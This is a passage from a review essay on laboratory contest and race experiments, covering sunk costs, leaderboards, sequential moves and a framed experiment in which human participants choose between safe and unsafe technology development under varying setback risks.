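In the lottery tournaments, by contrast, theory predicted that Player 3 would compete against Player 1 after a first win by Player 2. But the predicted bid was only 29 points, and experienced participants bid about 118. Player 3's predicted chance of winning that match was 66%, almost exactly the share that Player 3 won under all-pay rules. As in the tug-of-war, people in all-pay contests behaved in some respects as if luck mattered more than it did.

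Lauber and his co-authors suggest that Player 3 saw Player 1 as a demoralized loser who would be easy to beat. This would be an unusual form of psychological momentum, because it depends on what a newcomer believes about the loser's state of mind. But they inferred this motive from the bids and did not ask participants about it. Player 3 may just have wanted to win the current match without thinking about the cost of the final.

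Some participants clearly bid for reasons other than the prize. When Player 1 had already won twice, the last match between Players 2 and 3 could not affect the result, but 22 participants repeatedly spent points on it. Lauber and colleagues excluded every tournament that involved one of these participants, which removed 400 of the 920. In the remaining tournaments, Player 3 no longer won significantly more often than Player 1 in the all-pay match that Player 3 should have conceded. The loss of significance may partly reflect the smaller sample, but it still gives some reason to think that a taste for winning, or confusion about the rules, led Player 3 to compete for that match.

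## Two-stage bidding: sunk costs against discouragement

In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025) studied a contest in which two players bid for a single prize, learn something about each other's bid, and then bid again. The player with the higher total wins, and both pay their totals. First-stage bids therefore still count in the second stage, whereas in a best-of-three contest only the win carries over from one battle to the next.

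In this contest, the difference between the players' early bids gives the higher bidder a head start, which should discourage both players from bidding more. An amount equal to the smaller bid is a sunk cost. Both players have paid it and it gives neither an advantage, so it shouldn't affect their later bids. If people bid more because of what they have already spent, this will counteract the discouragement.

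### After first bids of 10 and 5

Suppose the prize is worth 20, the leader has bid 10, the follower has bid 5, and each knows the other's bid. As in an ordinary all-pay auction, both players randomize. In equilibrium, each drops out (bids nothing more) with a probability equal to the leader's head start divided by the prize, which here is 5/20, or 25%. Otherwise, each chooses a total at random between 10 and 25, so the leader adds up to 15 and the follower adds between 5 and 20.

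To see why neither can do better, take a player who aims for a total of t in this range. The rival has dropped out 25% of the time, and otherwise ends up below t with probability (t − 10)/15. The player's overall chance of winning is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 · (t − 10)/15 = (t − 5)/20.

With a prize of 20, a player whose bids total t wins t − 5 on average. A follower who has already paid 5 must add t − 5 to reach that total, and so on average gains no more by chasing than by dropping out. The leader has already paid 10 and must add only t − 10, for an expected gain of 5 whatever the total. A leader who adds nothing also expects 5, because the follower drops out a quarter of the time.

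On average the leader adds 5.6 and the follower 9.4. The follower adds more because a follower who tries to catch up must add 5 just to draw level. The leader still wins slightly more often, 53% of the time.

In this equilibrium a player can sensibly pay more than 20 for a prize of 20. A follower who bid 5 in the first stage and adds 17 in the second pays 22 in total, but the 5 can't be recovered and the 17 is less than the prize. Each player's total exceeds 20 with probability 25%, which is the smaller first bid (5) divided by the prize (20).

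The mistake, if there was one, was in the first stage. The pair spends 30 on average, and in general a pair overspends by twice the smaller first bid. If only one player bids early, the head start is worth exactly what that player paid for it. In equilibrium, at least one player therefore bids nothing in the first stage, and combined bids average 20, the value of the prize. Goel and colleagues proved that this average holds for two equal players under a wide range of rules about what they learn between the stages, so a sponsor can't raise more money by revealing more or less. But strangers have no way to agree on who should hold back, so in practice both may bid early.

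### What 180 students did

The experiment took place at NYU Abu Dhabi between November 2024 and May 2025. The prize was 20 dirhams, a little over $5, and each student started every game with 40 dirhams to bid. After five practice rounds, all 180 students played 20 games against randomly changing opponents, five games under each of four feedback rules. Depending on the rule, students learned between the stages the opponent's exact bid, whether it was at least 5, whether it was at least 10, or only which player was ahead.

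Combined bids exceeded the prize's value by 7.2% with exact feedback, 7.0% and 7.6% with the cutoffs at 5 and 10, and 8.7% when students learned only who was ahead. These differences are well within the range of chance (the smallest p-value is 0.58), but the estimates are not very precise, so a true difference of several percentage points between two rules could have gone undetected.

An excess of 7% to 9% is much smaller than in the experiment by Mago and her co-authors, where students spent almost twice the equilibrium amount. But the benchmark is higher here, because equilibrium spending already equals the whole prize. A little early bidding is also enough to produce such an excess. If everyone had played the second stage perfectly, the smaller of the two first bids would have needed to average less than 1 dirham.

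About 10% of individual totals were above 20. Many of these may have been sensible responses to a first stage in which both players had bid. When students knew each other's exact bids, an extra dirham on the smaller first bid raised the chance of a total above 20 by about 4.4 percentage points. The predicted increase was 5 points, and the difference could easily be noise. Some of the high totals were mistakes, since level players with no sunk costs should never go above 20, but their estimated chance of doing so in the regression was about 3%.

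Students also made little use of early bids as signals. Under a cutoff rule, a player who wants to look strong should first bid exactly the cutoff, and anyone else should bid zero. Nearly 40% of first bids under these rules were some other amount.

### Who dropped out

The table compares the predicted chance of dropping out with the chance implied by Goel and colleagues' regressions on the games with exact feedback.

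| First bids | Predicted, each player | Follower, estimated | Leader, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 25% | 36% | 13% |
| 10 and 5 | 25% | 19% | 2% |
| 10 and 0 | 50% | 48% | 15% |
| 15 and 5 | 50% | 32% | 4% |

In the first two rows, a follower who has already paid 5 drops out about half as often as one who has paid nothing, even though the gap is 5 in both, so players should behave identically. The same happens with a gap of 10. The sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue because they have already spent money, would produce this pattern.

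Followers also responded to the gap. With no sunk costs, a follower's estimated chance of dropping out rises from 18% to 48% as the gap grows from zero to half the prize, an increase of 30 points compared with a predicted 50. Leaders hardly responded. Across both roles, the head start had about a third of its predicted effect.

A leader who stops bidding can still win, and in equilibrium this happens often enough to make stopping worthwhile. The students apparently preferred to protect their lead. After first bids of 10 and 5, according to the regressions, leaders added about 9.3 dirhams on average instead of the predicted 5.6, and followers added about 11.4 instead of 9.4. When neither player had bid in the first stage, each bid somewhat less than the predicted 10 in the second. This pattern of overbidding and underbidding is a little like the low opening bids and high later ones in Deck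 and Sheremeta's tug-of-war.

Bidding habits, rather than the sunk-cost fallacy, could explain part of the pattern, as in the best-of-three contests, because the students chose their own first bids. Goel and his co-authors acknowledge this and suggest fixing those bids in a future experiment. Someone determined to win may bid high in both stages, and the regressions here do not control for lasting differences between students.

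The evidence also comes from hypotheses about dropping out and the average second bid, which Goel and colleagues added after pre-registration, though from the same model. They had pre-registered three others: that combined bids would be the same under every feedback rule, that they would equal the prize, and that totals above the prize would be as common as sunk costs imply. The data contradicted only the second. The test of the third could also have revealed a sunk-cost fallacy, through too many totals above the prize, but it did not. Perhaps students chased their losses but were reluctant to bid so much that they would lose money even if they won.

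*Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022) provides better evidence because it measured the sunk cost fallacy separately. Participants paid $5 to start a project worth $7.50 when finished, then stated the most they would pay to finish it. Anyone willing to pay more than $7.50 was committing the fallacy. These participants also invested more in four-player contests, but only when they were behind. The measure did not predict investment in two-player contests.

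### Leaderboards

That study was mainly about whether rivals should see each other's progress. Each player had ten chances to pay $1 for an "innovation" of random quality, and the best single innovation at the end won $10. In half of the contests, players saw only their own results. In the others, a leaderboard also showed the best result so far.

With a leaderboard, a follower in the last round gains by paying $1 only if the chance of beating the leader is at least 10%. Given the quality distribution in the experiment, this requires a leading score of no more than 18.4. The leader has less reason to pay, because a better result matters only if the follower would otherwise have overtaken them. If the follower is sure to invest, the leader should invest only when the leading score is below about 6.4. Between those two scores, only the follower should invest.

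This prediction is the reverse of the usual one, that leaders invest more than followers, and the behavior of the 96 participants broadly matched it. In the last round, when the leading score was 15 or less, followers invested 63% of the time and leaders 20%. When the leading score was higher, followers invested 39% of the time and leaders 6%. Most leaders did relax, but followers with little chance of winning still invested more than they should have.

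The leaderboard reduced total investment from 8.5 purchases per contest to 7.5, against predictions of 8.4 and 6.3. It also reduced investment in the four-player contests for $30, from 18.8 to 14.9. The predictions there were 26.2 and 21.4, so these players *under*invested by about 30% with or without a leaderboard.

Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, found the opposite effect. They ran 44 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from data. Each contest had five invited students, a ten-day deadline and a $50 gift card for the winner, and a randomly chosen half had a public leaderboard. Contests with a leaderboard drew about 39 submissions on average, compared with about 8 without one, and the best score was also higher. They also fitted a model to 57 large commercial contests on the same site, and estimate that a leaderboard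 raises submissions by 21% and the top score by 1.7%, although it lowers the top score in about a fifth of the contests.

In theory, a leaderboard can raise or lower total investment. Without one, a player stops on reaching a score that seems good enough, about 12 in the Purdue University experiment of Hudja and colleagues. With one, a player who has 13 and sees a leading score of 16 continues, while a player who has 8 and sees 25 gives up. The effect on total investment depends on which situation is more common.

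The deadline probably explains much of the difference. Hudja and his co-authors gave players at most ten chances, so a follower could soon run out of time, and their theory predicts that the leaderboard would raise investment in a long enough contest. The students on Kaggle could make up to 100 submissions each and stayed far below that limit. Lemus and Marshall also find that leaderboards help more when strong players' scores vary widely, because the lead then changes more often, and when submissions are expensive relative to the prize. Expense can't explain the difference, though, because each purchase at Purdue cost a tenth of the prize.

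Whether players could see their own results may matter as much. The players at Purdue always could, but Lemus and Marshall write that their contests without a leaderboard gave players no feedback. If students in those contests could not see even their own scores, some of the increase may come from learning whether their last attempt had worked, rather than from learning about rivals.

### Moving in sequence

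Players may also learn about a rival's investment because the rival must move first. In a lottery contest between two equal players, the order of moves should make no difference. At the equilibrium bids, a slightly higher investment by one player doesn't change the other's best reply, so neither gains by committing early. With three players, a first mover can gain by investing heavily, which leads the others to cut back. The extra investment exceeds the cuts, so theory predicts that total investment rises as the moves become more sequential.

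Nelson and Ryvkin (2025), in *Contests with sequential moves*, tested this with 333 students who played 25 rounds each for a prize of 240 points.

| Order of moves | Predicted total investment | Actual total investment |
|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 160 | 255 |
| One, then two | 180 | 231 |
| Two, then one | 180 | 220 |
| One at a time | 189 | 206 |

The ranking was the reverse of the expected one. No difference between adjacent rows is significant by itself, but the downward trend is clear in the last five rounds (p = 0.01). Nelson and Ryvkin report that when students moved one at a time, first movers invested 64 points on average instead of 86, and last movers invested 80 instead of 40.

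Later movers did not back down, so a large early investment was less profitable than theory predicts, and first movers learned to be cautious. Nelson and Ryvkin suggest that later movers disliked earning less than the first mover or wanted to retaliate against aggression. The followers in Abu Dhabi who added more than predicted may have had similar motives. In both experiments an early lead deterred rivals less than predicted, but only Nelson and Ryvkin's design gave first movers a strong reason to try deterrence, so its failure reduced total spending only in their experiment.

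### When the goal may be impossible

Somebody could win each of these contests, but a research problem may have no solution, and a rival's results are evidence of whether it does. Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, told participants that success was possible with probability 80%, and gave each of two players two chances to pay $6 for an attempt. If, for illustration, an attempt at a possible goal succeeds half the time, a player should lower the 80% estimate to 67% after failing once, and to 50% after also seeing the rival fail. Publishing failures therefore discourages further attempts, and publishing a success ends them if the winner takes everything. Participants were more innovative when results stayed private, whether the first player to succeed took the whole prize or all successful players shared it.

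A rival's partial success could instead encourage a player by showing that the goal is within reach. Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare, in *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*, looked for this effect in a race to solve two puzzles, the first of which was sometimes impossible, but did not find it. Players who learned that the rival had solved the first puzzle tended to quit, even though the news proved it could be solved. Players who learned nothing about the rival tended to quit when the first puzzle was more likely to be impossible. When that risk was high, it worked best to tell players in advance that they would get news of the rival at a set time. Players stayed to hear the news, and some solved the puzzle while they waited.

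## A framed AI race: speed against safety

In the contests so far, players had to spend more to get ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), by contrast, the faster option also earns more immediately. Two participants, each playing a company, choose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Unsafe development is the faster option, but a player who wins after many Unsafe choices may lose everything.

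### Steps, prizes and setbacks

A Safe choice moves a player forward by one step and an Unsafe choice by one and a half. Both players choose at the same time and then see each other's choices, the progress and the accumulated risk. Each round also pays a small amount that depends on both players' choices.

| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
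| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The amounts come from a model of a race for "AI supremacy" that Han, Pereira and colleagues analyzed mathematically in *To regulate or not* (2019). In each round, two companies divide a market worth 4 units in proportion to their speed, and a company that develops safely pays 1 unit for its precautions. Two Safe companies therefore earn 2 − 1 = 1 each. An Unsafe company is 1.5 times as fast as a Safe one, so a Safe company facing an Unsafe rival gets 1/2.5 of the market, or 1.6, and keeps 0.6 after paying for precautions. Whatever its rival does, a company earns 1.4 more in that round by choosing Unsafe than by choosing Safe.

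The player with the most progress at the end wins a prize of 100, and players who tie get 50 each. The game lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Players can't save an Unsafe choice for the last round because they don't know which round that will be. Unlike Kassab and Xie's race, this one has no finish line, so moving faster only affects who is ahead when the game stops, not how soon the prize comes.

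The winner then risks a setback, which wipes out the prize and all their round earnings. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90% that applies to both players throughout. With the 60% cap, a winner who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds has a 20% chance of a setback. Players who tie face the same risk. A loser faces no such risk and keeps their round earnings however often they chose Unsafe.

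### What nine rounds are worth

The table shows a player's expected earnings over nine rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han give the figures for players who always make the same choice, and the other figures follow from the rules.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
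| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Safe once, otherwise Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |

Two players who always choose Safe earn 59, with 9 from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize. Two who always choose Unsafe earn 68 before any setback, and keep it with a probability of 90%, 40% or 10%, depending on whether the risk of a setback is capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. With the 10% cap they average about 61, slightly more than Safe players, so private and joint interests don't conflict. Once the cap exceeds about 13%, two Safe players earn more on average than two Unsafe players.

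With the higher caps, a player has an incentive to choose Unsafe just once. If the rival never reacts, that one choice wins the whole prize by half a step and raises expected earnings from 59 to about 100, even when the cap is 90%. The advantage disappears if the rival responds with one Unsafe choice of their own.

The 90% cap also makes it possible to earn more by losing. Suppose the rival always chooses Unsafe. A player who does the same ties and expects 6.8. If the player instead chooses Safe once and Unsafe in the other eight rounds, they finish half a step behind but collect 0.6 + 16 = 16.6 and never face a setback, while the winner expects only 11.8.

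In spending contests such as Kassab and Xie's race, a follower who gave up saved money by investing nothing. Here, a follower who has given up should choose Unsafe in every remaining round, because each Unsafe choice adds 1.4 units and a loser can't suffer a setback. A leader who is sure to win has the opposite incentive under the 60% cap. Each extra Unsafe choice in nine rounds then raises the risk of a setback by almost 7 percentage points, which costs the leader about 7 units for a gain of 1.4. Under the 10% cap, the cost and the gain roughly cancel out. So when the cap is high, players who care only about money may well choose Unsafe more often when behind than when ahead, even if they have no fear of falling behind.

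### What the earlier model predicted

In the model of Han and colleagues, the race does have a finishing line, and an Unsafe company reaches it s times as fast as a Safe one. Consider a race in which the prize is so large that the round earnings hardly matter, and suppose a company is equally likely to face a Safe or an Unsafe rival. If it is Safe, it gets half the prize in one case and nothing in the other, or a quarter on average. If it is Unsafe, it gets the whole prize or half of it, or three quarters on average. It also gets there s times as fast, but keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of a setback. Per unit of time, safety pays better when

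1/4 > (1 − p) · s · 3/4, or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5, the threshold is 78%. Two companies would be better off if both were Safe once p exceeded 1 − 1/s, or 33%. Han and colleagues call the range between 33% and 78% the dilemma zone, where companies tend towards Unsafe development even though they would earn more if both were Safe. Below 33%, in their model, enforcing safety would make the companies worse off.

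A cap of 60% falls inside the dilemma zone, and a cap of 90% is above it. People should therefore mostly choose Unsafe at 60% and Safe at 90%. The experiment came from Teesside University's research project *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, which aimed to test such theoretical predictions on paid participants.

### Two hypotheses that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, between June 2024 and July 2025. The instructions described two companies competing for "technological supremacy" and did not mention AI. The prize was worth £2, on top of a fixed £2 for taking part. Participants who passed a comprehension test played a single game. After dropouts, failed tests and missing data, the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, with 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

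Before collecting data, the researchers pre-registered the hypothesis that participants would choose Safe more often with the 90% cap than with the 60% cap. Instead, participants chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time with the 90% cap and 55.8% with the 60% cap. The study could have missed a small effect, but the results showed nothing like the shift from nearly all Unsafe to nearly all Safe that the evolutionary theory predicted.

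They also expected participants' risk attitudes to predict their choices. Before the game, each participant picked one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The choice of gamble did not significantly predict Unsafe play. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.015 in the same data. This is less surprising given that neither option is clearly cautious. Safe choices reduce the risk of a setback but raise the risk of losing the prize.

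The researchers added the 10% cap after behavior in the first two treatments did not fit their model. With this cap, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The differences from the other two caps are significant in simple comparisons (p = 0.03 and p = 0.02), but these treat the two members of a pair as independent, and the players reacted to each other. Neither difference is significant in regressions that account for this and control for age, sex, nationality and risk attitude.

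The participants also differed between the three treatments, which the researchers ran on separate dates. South Africans made up 69% of the analyzed sample with the 10% cap, 23% with the 60% cap and 43% with the 90% cap. People probably respond to a very low risk, but this experiment is not strong evidence that they do.

### Reacting to the rival and to the score

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han used logistic regressions to look for other patterns in the data. In these regressions, a coefficient of 0.6 multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%.

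Most clearly, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. In the simpler regressions, the coefficient on the rival's previous Unsafe choice was 0.86, or 0.83 after controlling for the player's own first-round choice. In the two full specifications, which let the effect of each variable depend on the others, the coefficient for a player who had just chosen Safe was 0.64 (p = 0.001) without the first-round choice and 0.61 (p = 0.002) with it. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later, but this effect was only marginally significant in the full specification that included the first-round choice.

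The evidence on position is much less clear. The table sums the published coefficients to show how a one-step lead changes the log-odds of an Unsafe choice, depending on what both players did in the previous round.

| Previous round | Without first-round choice | With first-round choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.24 | −0.30 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.21 | +0.17 |
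| Both Unsafe | +0.25 | +0.21 |

The claim that being ahead makes people safer rests mainly on the top row. The estimate there is significant in one specification (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.11). An estimate of −0.30 implies that a player who chooses Unsafe half the time when level would choose it 43% of the time with a one-step lead. After choosing Unsafe, leaders were if anything more likely to choose it again, and this dependence on the player's own last move is significant in both specifications (p = 0.02 and p = 0.01). The simpler regressions, which estimate a single effect of position for all situations, give slightly positive values of 0.11 and 0.07. Leaders therefore appear slightly more likely than followers to choose Unsafe, but neither estimate is significant at the 5% level.

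The pre-registered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play, weakens both findings. The coefficient is 0.28 (p = 0.06) for the rival's last choice and −0.29 (p = 0.06) for position. The strongest predictor is the player's own last move, with a coefficient of −0.62, as if people tended to alternate. I don't think this refutes the link between rivals' choices, because two players who keep copying each other look much like a pair with a shared taste for Unsafe play, and the regression may count some of the copying as part of the pair's baseline.

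Pham and colleagues refitted the main regression, and the four coefficients they compared matched the originals to within 0.002. This makes a calculation error unlikely but adds no new evidence, since the data are the same. They also trained a statistical model to predict each human choice. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the model's predictive weight and the gap between the players for 14%. The model's accuracy was only 54% with Safe and Unsafe choices weighted equally, barely above the 50% expected from chance.

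### Four strategies

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread because players imitate them. Each simulated player uses one of four strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe play the same move every round. Conditionally Safe opens with Safe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe opens with Unsafe, and both then copy the rival's previous move.

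Occasionally, a player compares earnings with another and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other player earns and β measures how strongly players respond to that difference. With β = 2, a player copies someone who earns 2 units more 98% of the time, while with β = 0.01, a difference of 50 units gives a probability of only 62%. Players also occasionally switch strategies at random.

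Pham and colleagues find that, with strong imitation, the population settles on Always Unsafe when the cap is 10%, and 99.2% of play is Unsafe. When the cap is 60%, the population settles on copiers who open with Unsafe. The Unsafe share is still 98.0%, because two of these copiers keep answering Unsafe with Unsafe when they meet. When the cap is 90%, the population settles on copiers who open with Safe, and the Unsafe share is 1.9%.

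The 60% treatment lies close to the tipping point. Two Safe-first copiers earn 59 each on average. When an Unsafe-first copier meets a Safe-first one, each copies the other's last move, so both alternate between Unsafe and Safe, and the Unsafe opener is half a step ahead whenever the game stops after an odd number of rounds. Averaged over the possible lengths of the game, the Unsafe opener earns about 62 with the 60% cap, just enough to make opening Unsafe profitable, but only about 47 with the 90% cap. Always Safe is not an equilibrium strategy with any of the three caps, because an opponent can take the prize with one Unsafe move and never face an Unsafe reply.

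Participants' behavior was far less extreme than these predictions and, as in the perpetual races of Breitmoser and his co-authors, varied much less than the theory predicted. When Fernández Domingos and Han set β to 0.01 and make random switches more frequent, the model reproduces the broad pattern in the data, including the small difference between the two higher caps.

That match only weakly supports the model. If all four strategies were equally common, half of all choices would be Unsafe, because each strategy has a mirror image. With enough noise, the model therefore approaches 50% whatever the payoffs are, and participants averaged between 56% and 64%. The researchers had also chosen the strategies after studying the same data. None of the four strategies takes account of who is ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han treat the copying strategies as stand-ins for a concern with position,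 but the model works just as well if players care only about the rival's last move.

Pham and colleagues sorted the human players into four groups by how they played. About half were aggressive starters who tended to reciprocate their rivals' behavior, and 39% were cautious starters. Only 5.6% combined reciprocity with catching up. The groups are not clearly separated, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that players did not typically react strongly to falling behind.

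The same researchers had seven language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rates of Unsafe play ranged from 17% to 83%, compared with 56% for people. Most of the models kept to a few patterns of play, while the human players showed all eleven that the analysis identified. In a separate test, a small model correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the game. Models' choices are therefore a poor guide to how people would play this game.

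### Does falling behind drive unsafe choices?

Fernández Domingos and Han make a causal claim in their title but acknowledge that their regressions can't establish causation. The findings on rivals and position were exploratory, and each player's past moves influenced both players' later moves.

The rules make this problem particularly hard to solve. Since each Unsafe choice gains an extra half step, a player's lead is always half the difference between the two players' numbers of Unsafe choices. Someone who has chosen Unsafe five times against a rival's three is one step ahead. The player who is behind is therefore always the one whose rival has chosen Unsafe more often. A person who reacts to the rival's whole record, not just the last move, would look exactly like a person who is afraid of falling behind.

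Personal habits create an error in the opposite direction. People who like the Unsafe option get ahead by choosing it and then keep choosing it, which makes leaders look reckless and could hide a real fear among followers. Controlling for the first-round choice should remove part of this error, and it does make the estimated effect of a lead more negative. Pham and colleagues report that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, but this gap is not evidence about motives, because under these rules the player with more Unsafe choices always wins.

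Even if position does affect choices, fear may not be the reason. Followers have less to lose from a setback than leaders do, so money alone could lead them to choose Unsafe more often. Comparing the caps could help separate the two motives. With the 10% cap, a secure leader has almost no financial reason to switch to Safe, while with the higher caps the reason is strong. A position effect of the same size under all three caps would suggest a motive other than money. The published regressions estimate a single effect for all three caps, so they do not test whether it varies.

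A more direct test would give one player a small head start at random, as Kassab and Xie did, so that being behind didn't depend on anyone's earlier choices. Reactions to the rival could be tested more directly by pairing participants with a computer that plays a fixed sequence of moves, so that the rival's moves didn't depend on the participant's.

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure, but their experiment did not compare strong competition with weak competition or with none. As the researchers point out, every participant competed for the same prize under the same rules. Participants seemed to respond to Unsafe choices with Unsafe choices of their own, which gives some support to measures that help rivals trust each other.

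It also leaves open whether the danger is greatest when one side is behind or when the two are close. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) presents a theoretical model of races between states in which rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they learn they are close. The regressions on the experiment assume that each further step behind has the same effect, so they would miss a pattern in which Unsafe play is most common between nearly level players and declines as the gap widens in either direction.

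## The three questions compared across the experiments

| Experiment | How players progress | Overinvestment | Followers | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo | Spending buys a chance of a step | No total to compare | Kept pace unless far behind | Did not outspend close followers |
| Breitmoser and colleagues | Chance of a step, no finishing line | Some, on average | Mostly stayed behind | Mostly stayed ahead |
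| Aghion and colleagues | Chance of a step, with a bonus for followers | In all eight cases | Invested even when a tie was nearly worthless | Could not invest in the main experiment |
| Kassab and Xie | Certain progress to a known target | Double or more in uneven races, none in level ones | Chased a two-point lead, quit at five | Often kept up high effort |
| Deck and Sheremeta | Tug-of-war, all-pay battles | Often too little at first, too much later | Not separated from leaders | Not separated from followers |
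| Mago and colleagues | Best-of-three, lottery battles | 90% in the plain contest | Bid five times the prediction | Bid twice the prediction |
| Descamps and colleagues | Best-of-three, typing | No total to compare | Kept working after losing a die roll | Worked harder after a real win |
| Goel and colleagues | Two rounds of bids, highest total wins | 7% to 9% | Quit less often after spending money | Hardly ever stopped bidding |
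| Hudja and colleagues | Best of up to ten random draws | Little with two players, none with four | Kept paying for small chances | Mostly stopped |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Certain steps, the unsafe ones longer | Not comparable | No clear tendency | No clear tendency |

### How much people overspend, and when

People overspend in almost every one-shot lottery contest that experimenters have run. Millner and Pratt published the first such experiment in 1989. Pairs of participants competed for $8, and each should have spent $2, but they spent significantly more. Sheremeta reviewed 30 of these experiments and found significant overbidding in 28, at rates from 10% to 256%, with a median of 72%. The two exceptions had low ceilings on bids. In one, nobody could spend more than 20 on a prize worth 72.

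That median is too high a benchmark for most races, because races usually have two players and overbidding increases with the number of rivals. Sheremeta cites an experiment in which the rate was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. In *A Meta-Comment on Cross-Cultural Differences*, Chowdhury and Marini (2023) reanalyzed the data from all 30 experiments and found that each additional player added about 20 percentage points to the overbidding rate. Their version of Sheremeta's regression implies a rate of 43%, compared with Sheremeta's 22%, for two randomly matched players who start with as much money as the prize is worth.

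Neither figure is precise. Chowdhury and Marini lacked the sample sizes and standard errors needed to give better studies more weight, and all 30 experiments took place in five Western countries. Still, it seems reasonable to expect an excess of 20% to 45% from two players in a lottery contest. Mago and her co-authors found an excess of 90% in their best-of-three contest, well above that range.

The small excess in the two-stage contest of Goel and co-authors is probably related to the battle rule. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, people regularly overbid in lottery contests and in all-pay auctions with three or more players, but not always in all-pay auctions with two players.

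In contests with several battles, excess spending is unevenly spread. Students in Mago's experiment spent 28.8 francs more than predicted in the plain contest: about 6 in the first battle, 17 in the second, when one player was ahead, and 6 in the third. Players in Kassab and Xie's experiment spent less than predicted in level races but at least twice the predicted amount in uneven ones. Deck and Sheremeta's participants also bid too much after the first battle. In all three experiments, the largest excess relative to the prediction came when, in theory, at least one player should have given up or cut back.

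Underspending at the start is less general. It occurs where theory predicts heavy spending by tied players, as in a tug-of-war with all-pay battles or in Kassab and Xie's race. In the lottery best-of-three, even the first bids were higher than predicted. People may open with a moderate bid whatever the rules are. A first bid of 25% of the prize, for example, would be well above the 16% predicted for the lottery best-of-three and well below the 40% predicted for an all-pay tug-of-war with a margin of two and slight discounting.

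### Followers quit, but late

Most followers give up once the gap is large enough. In Kassab and Xie's race, every follower should in theory quit when two points behind. Only about a fifth did, but nearly all had quit at five points behind. In Zizzo's experiment, followers also kept pace with the leader except when they were far behind.

A small gap may even provoke people to compete harder. Goel and colleagues estimate that a slightly larger head start raised second-stage bids when the gap was small, and lowered them only when it was larger. Nelson and Ryvkin found a similar pattern in their three-player contests for a prize of 240 points. In most of their estimates, later movers' investments rose with those of earlier movers up to about 60 to 80 points and then fell. But those estimates are very noisy, and a player who cares only about money would also match small investments and back down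 from large ones.

The number of steps a player is behind is a poor measure of their chance of winning. In equilibrium, the loser of the first battle in a lottery best-of-three still has a one-in-eight chance of winning the prize. Players who started two points behind in Kassab and Xie's race won about 5% of the time. Neither group gave up as theory predicts, but the players who were behind in Mago's best-of-three had much more to gain from another bid, even if they bid too much.

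Averages can also hide differences among followers. At four points behind, most followers in Kassab and Xie's experiment either quit or made the maximum effort, and few chose the option in between. Chowdhury and colleagues report a similar split in one-shot all-pay auctions, where bids cluster at the top and bottom of the range. A moderate average bid by followers in a tug-of-war could therefore come from a few people who bid high and many who have stopped bidding.

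In the framed AI race, quitting would be hard to recognize, because a follower who had given up and one desperate to catch up could both choose Unsafe every time.

### Some leaders relax and others protect their lead

Leaders reduced their effort most clearly in the leaderboard experiment by Hudja and his co-authors, where few participants with a high score paid for another draw in the last round. In Kassab and Xie's experiment, leaders also mostly made little effort once they were five points ahead.

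Leaders with smaller leads mostly kept spending in Kassab and Xie's race, the two-stage contest and the best-of-three. Much of this spending was reasonable, given what followers did. Mago's leaders bid more than was optimal against the followers they faced, but this cost them only about 1 franc on average. Kassab and Xie's leaders paid an extra 3% of the prize for a round of high effort. In the equilibrium of the two-stage contest, leaders had the same expected earnings whether they stopped or bid more. In the leaderboard experiment, by contrast, another draw cost a tenth of the prize and rarely helped a leader. Leaders thus seem to protect a lead only when doing so is cheap.

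Zizzo's finding that leaders did not outspend close followers is harder to interpret. Mago and her co-authors point out that participants had limited budgets in Zizzo's race, which went to the first player to win ten rounds. A leader who had spent heavily to get ahead may have had to save money for the rest of the race.

Chowdhury and colleagues report that in contests between unequal players, discouragement affects the weaker player more. The multi-stage experiments don't show such a clear difference. In the best-of-three contest, followers' bids were further from the predicted bids than leaders' bids were. In the two-stage contest, leaders responded less to the gap than followers did.

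### What each explanation predicts in a best-of-three

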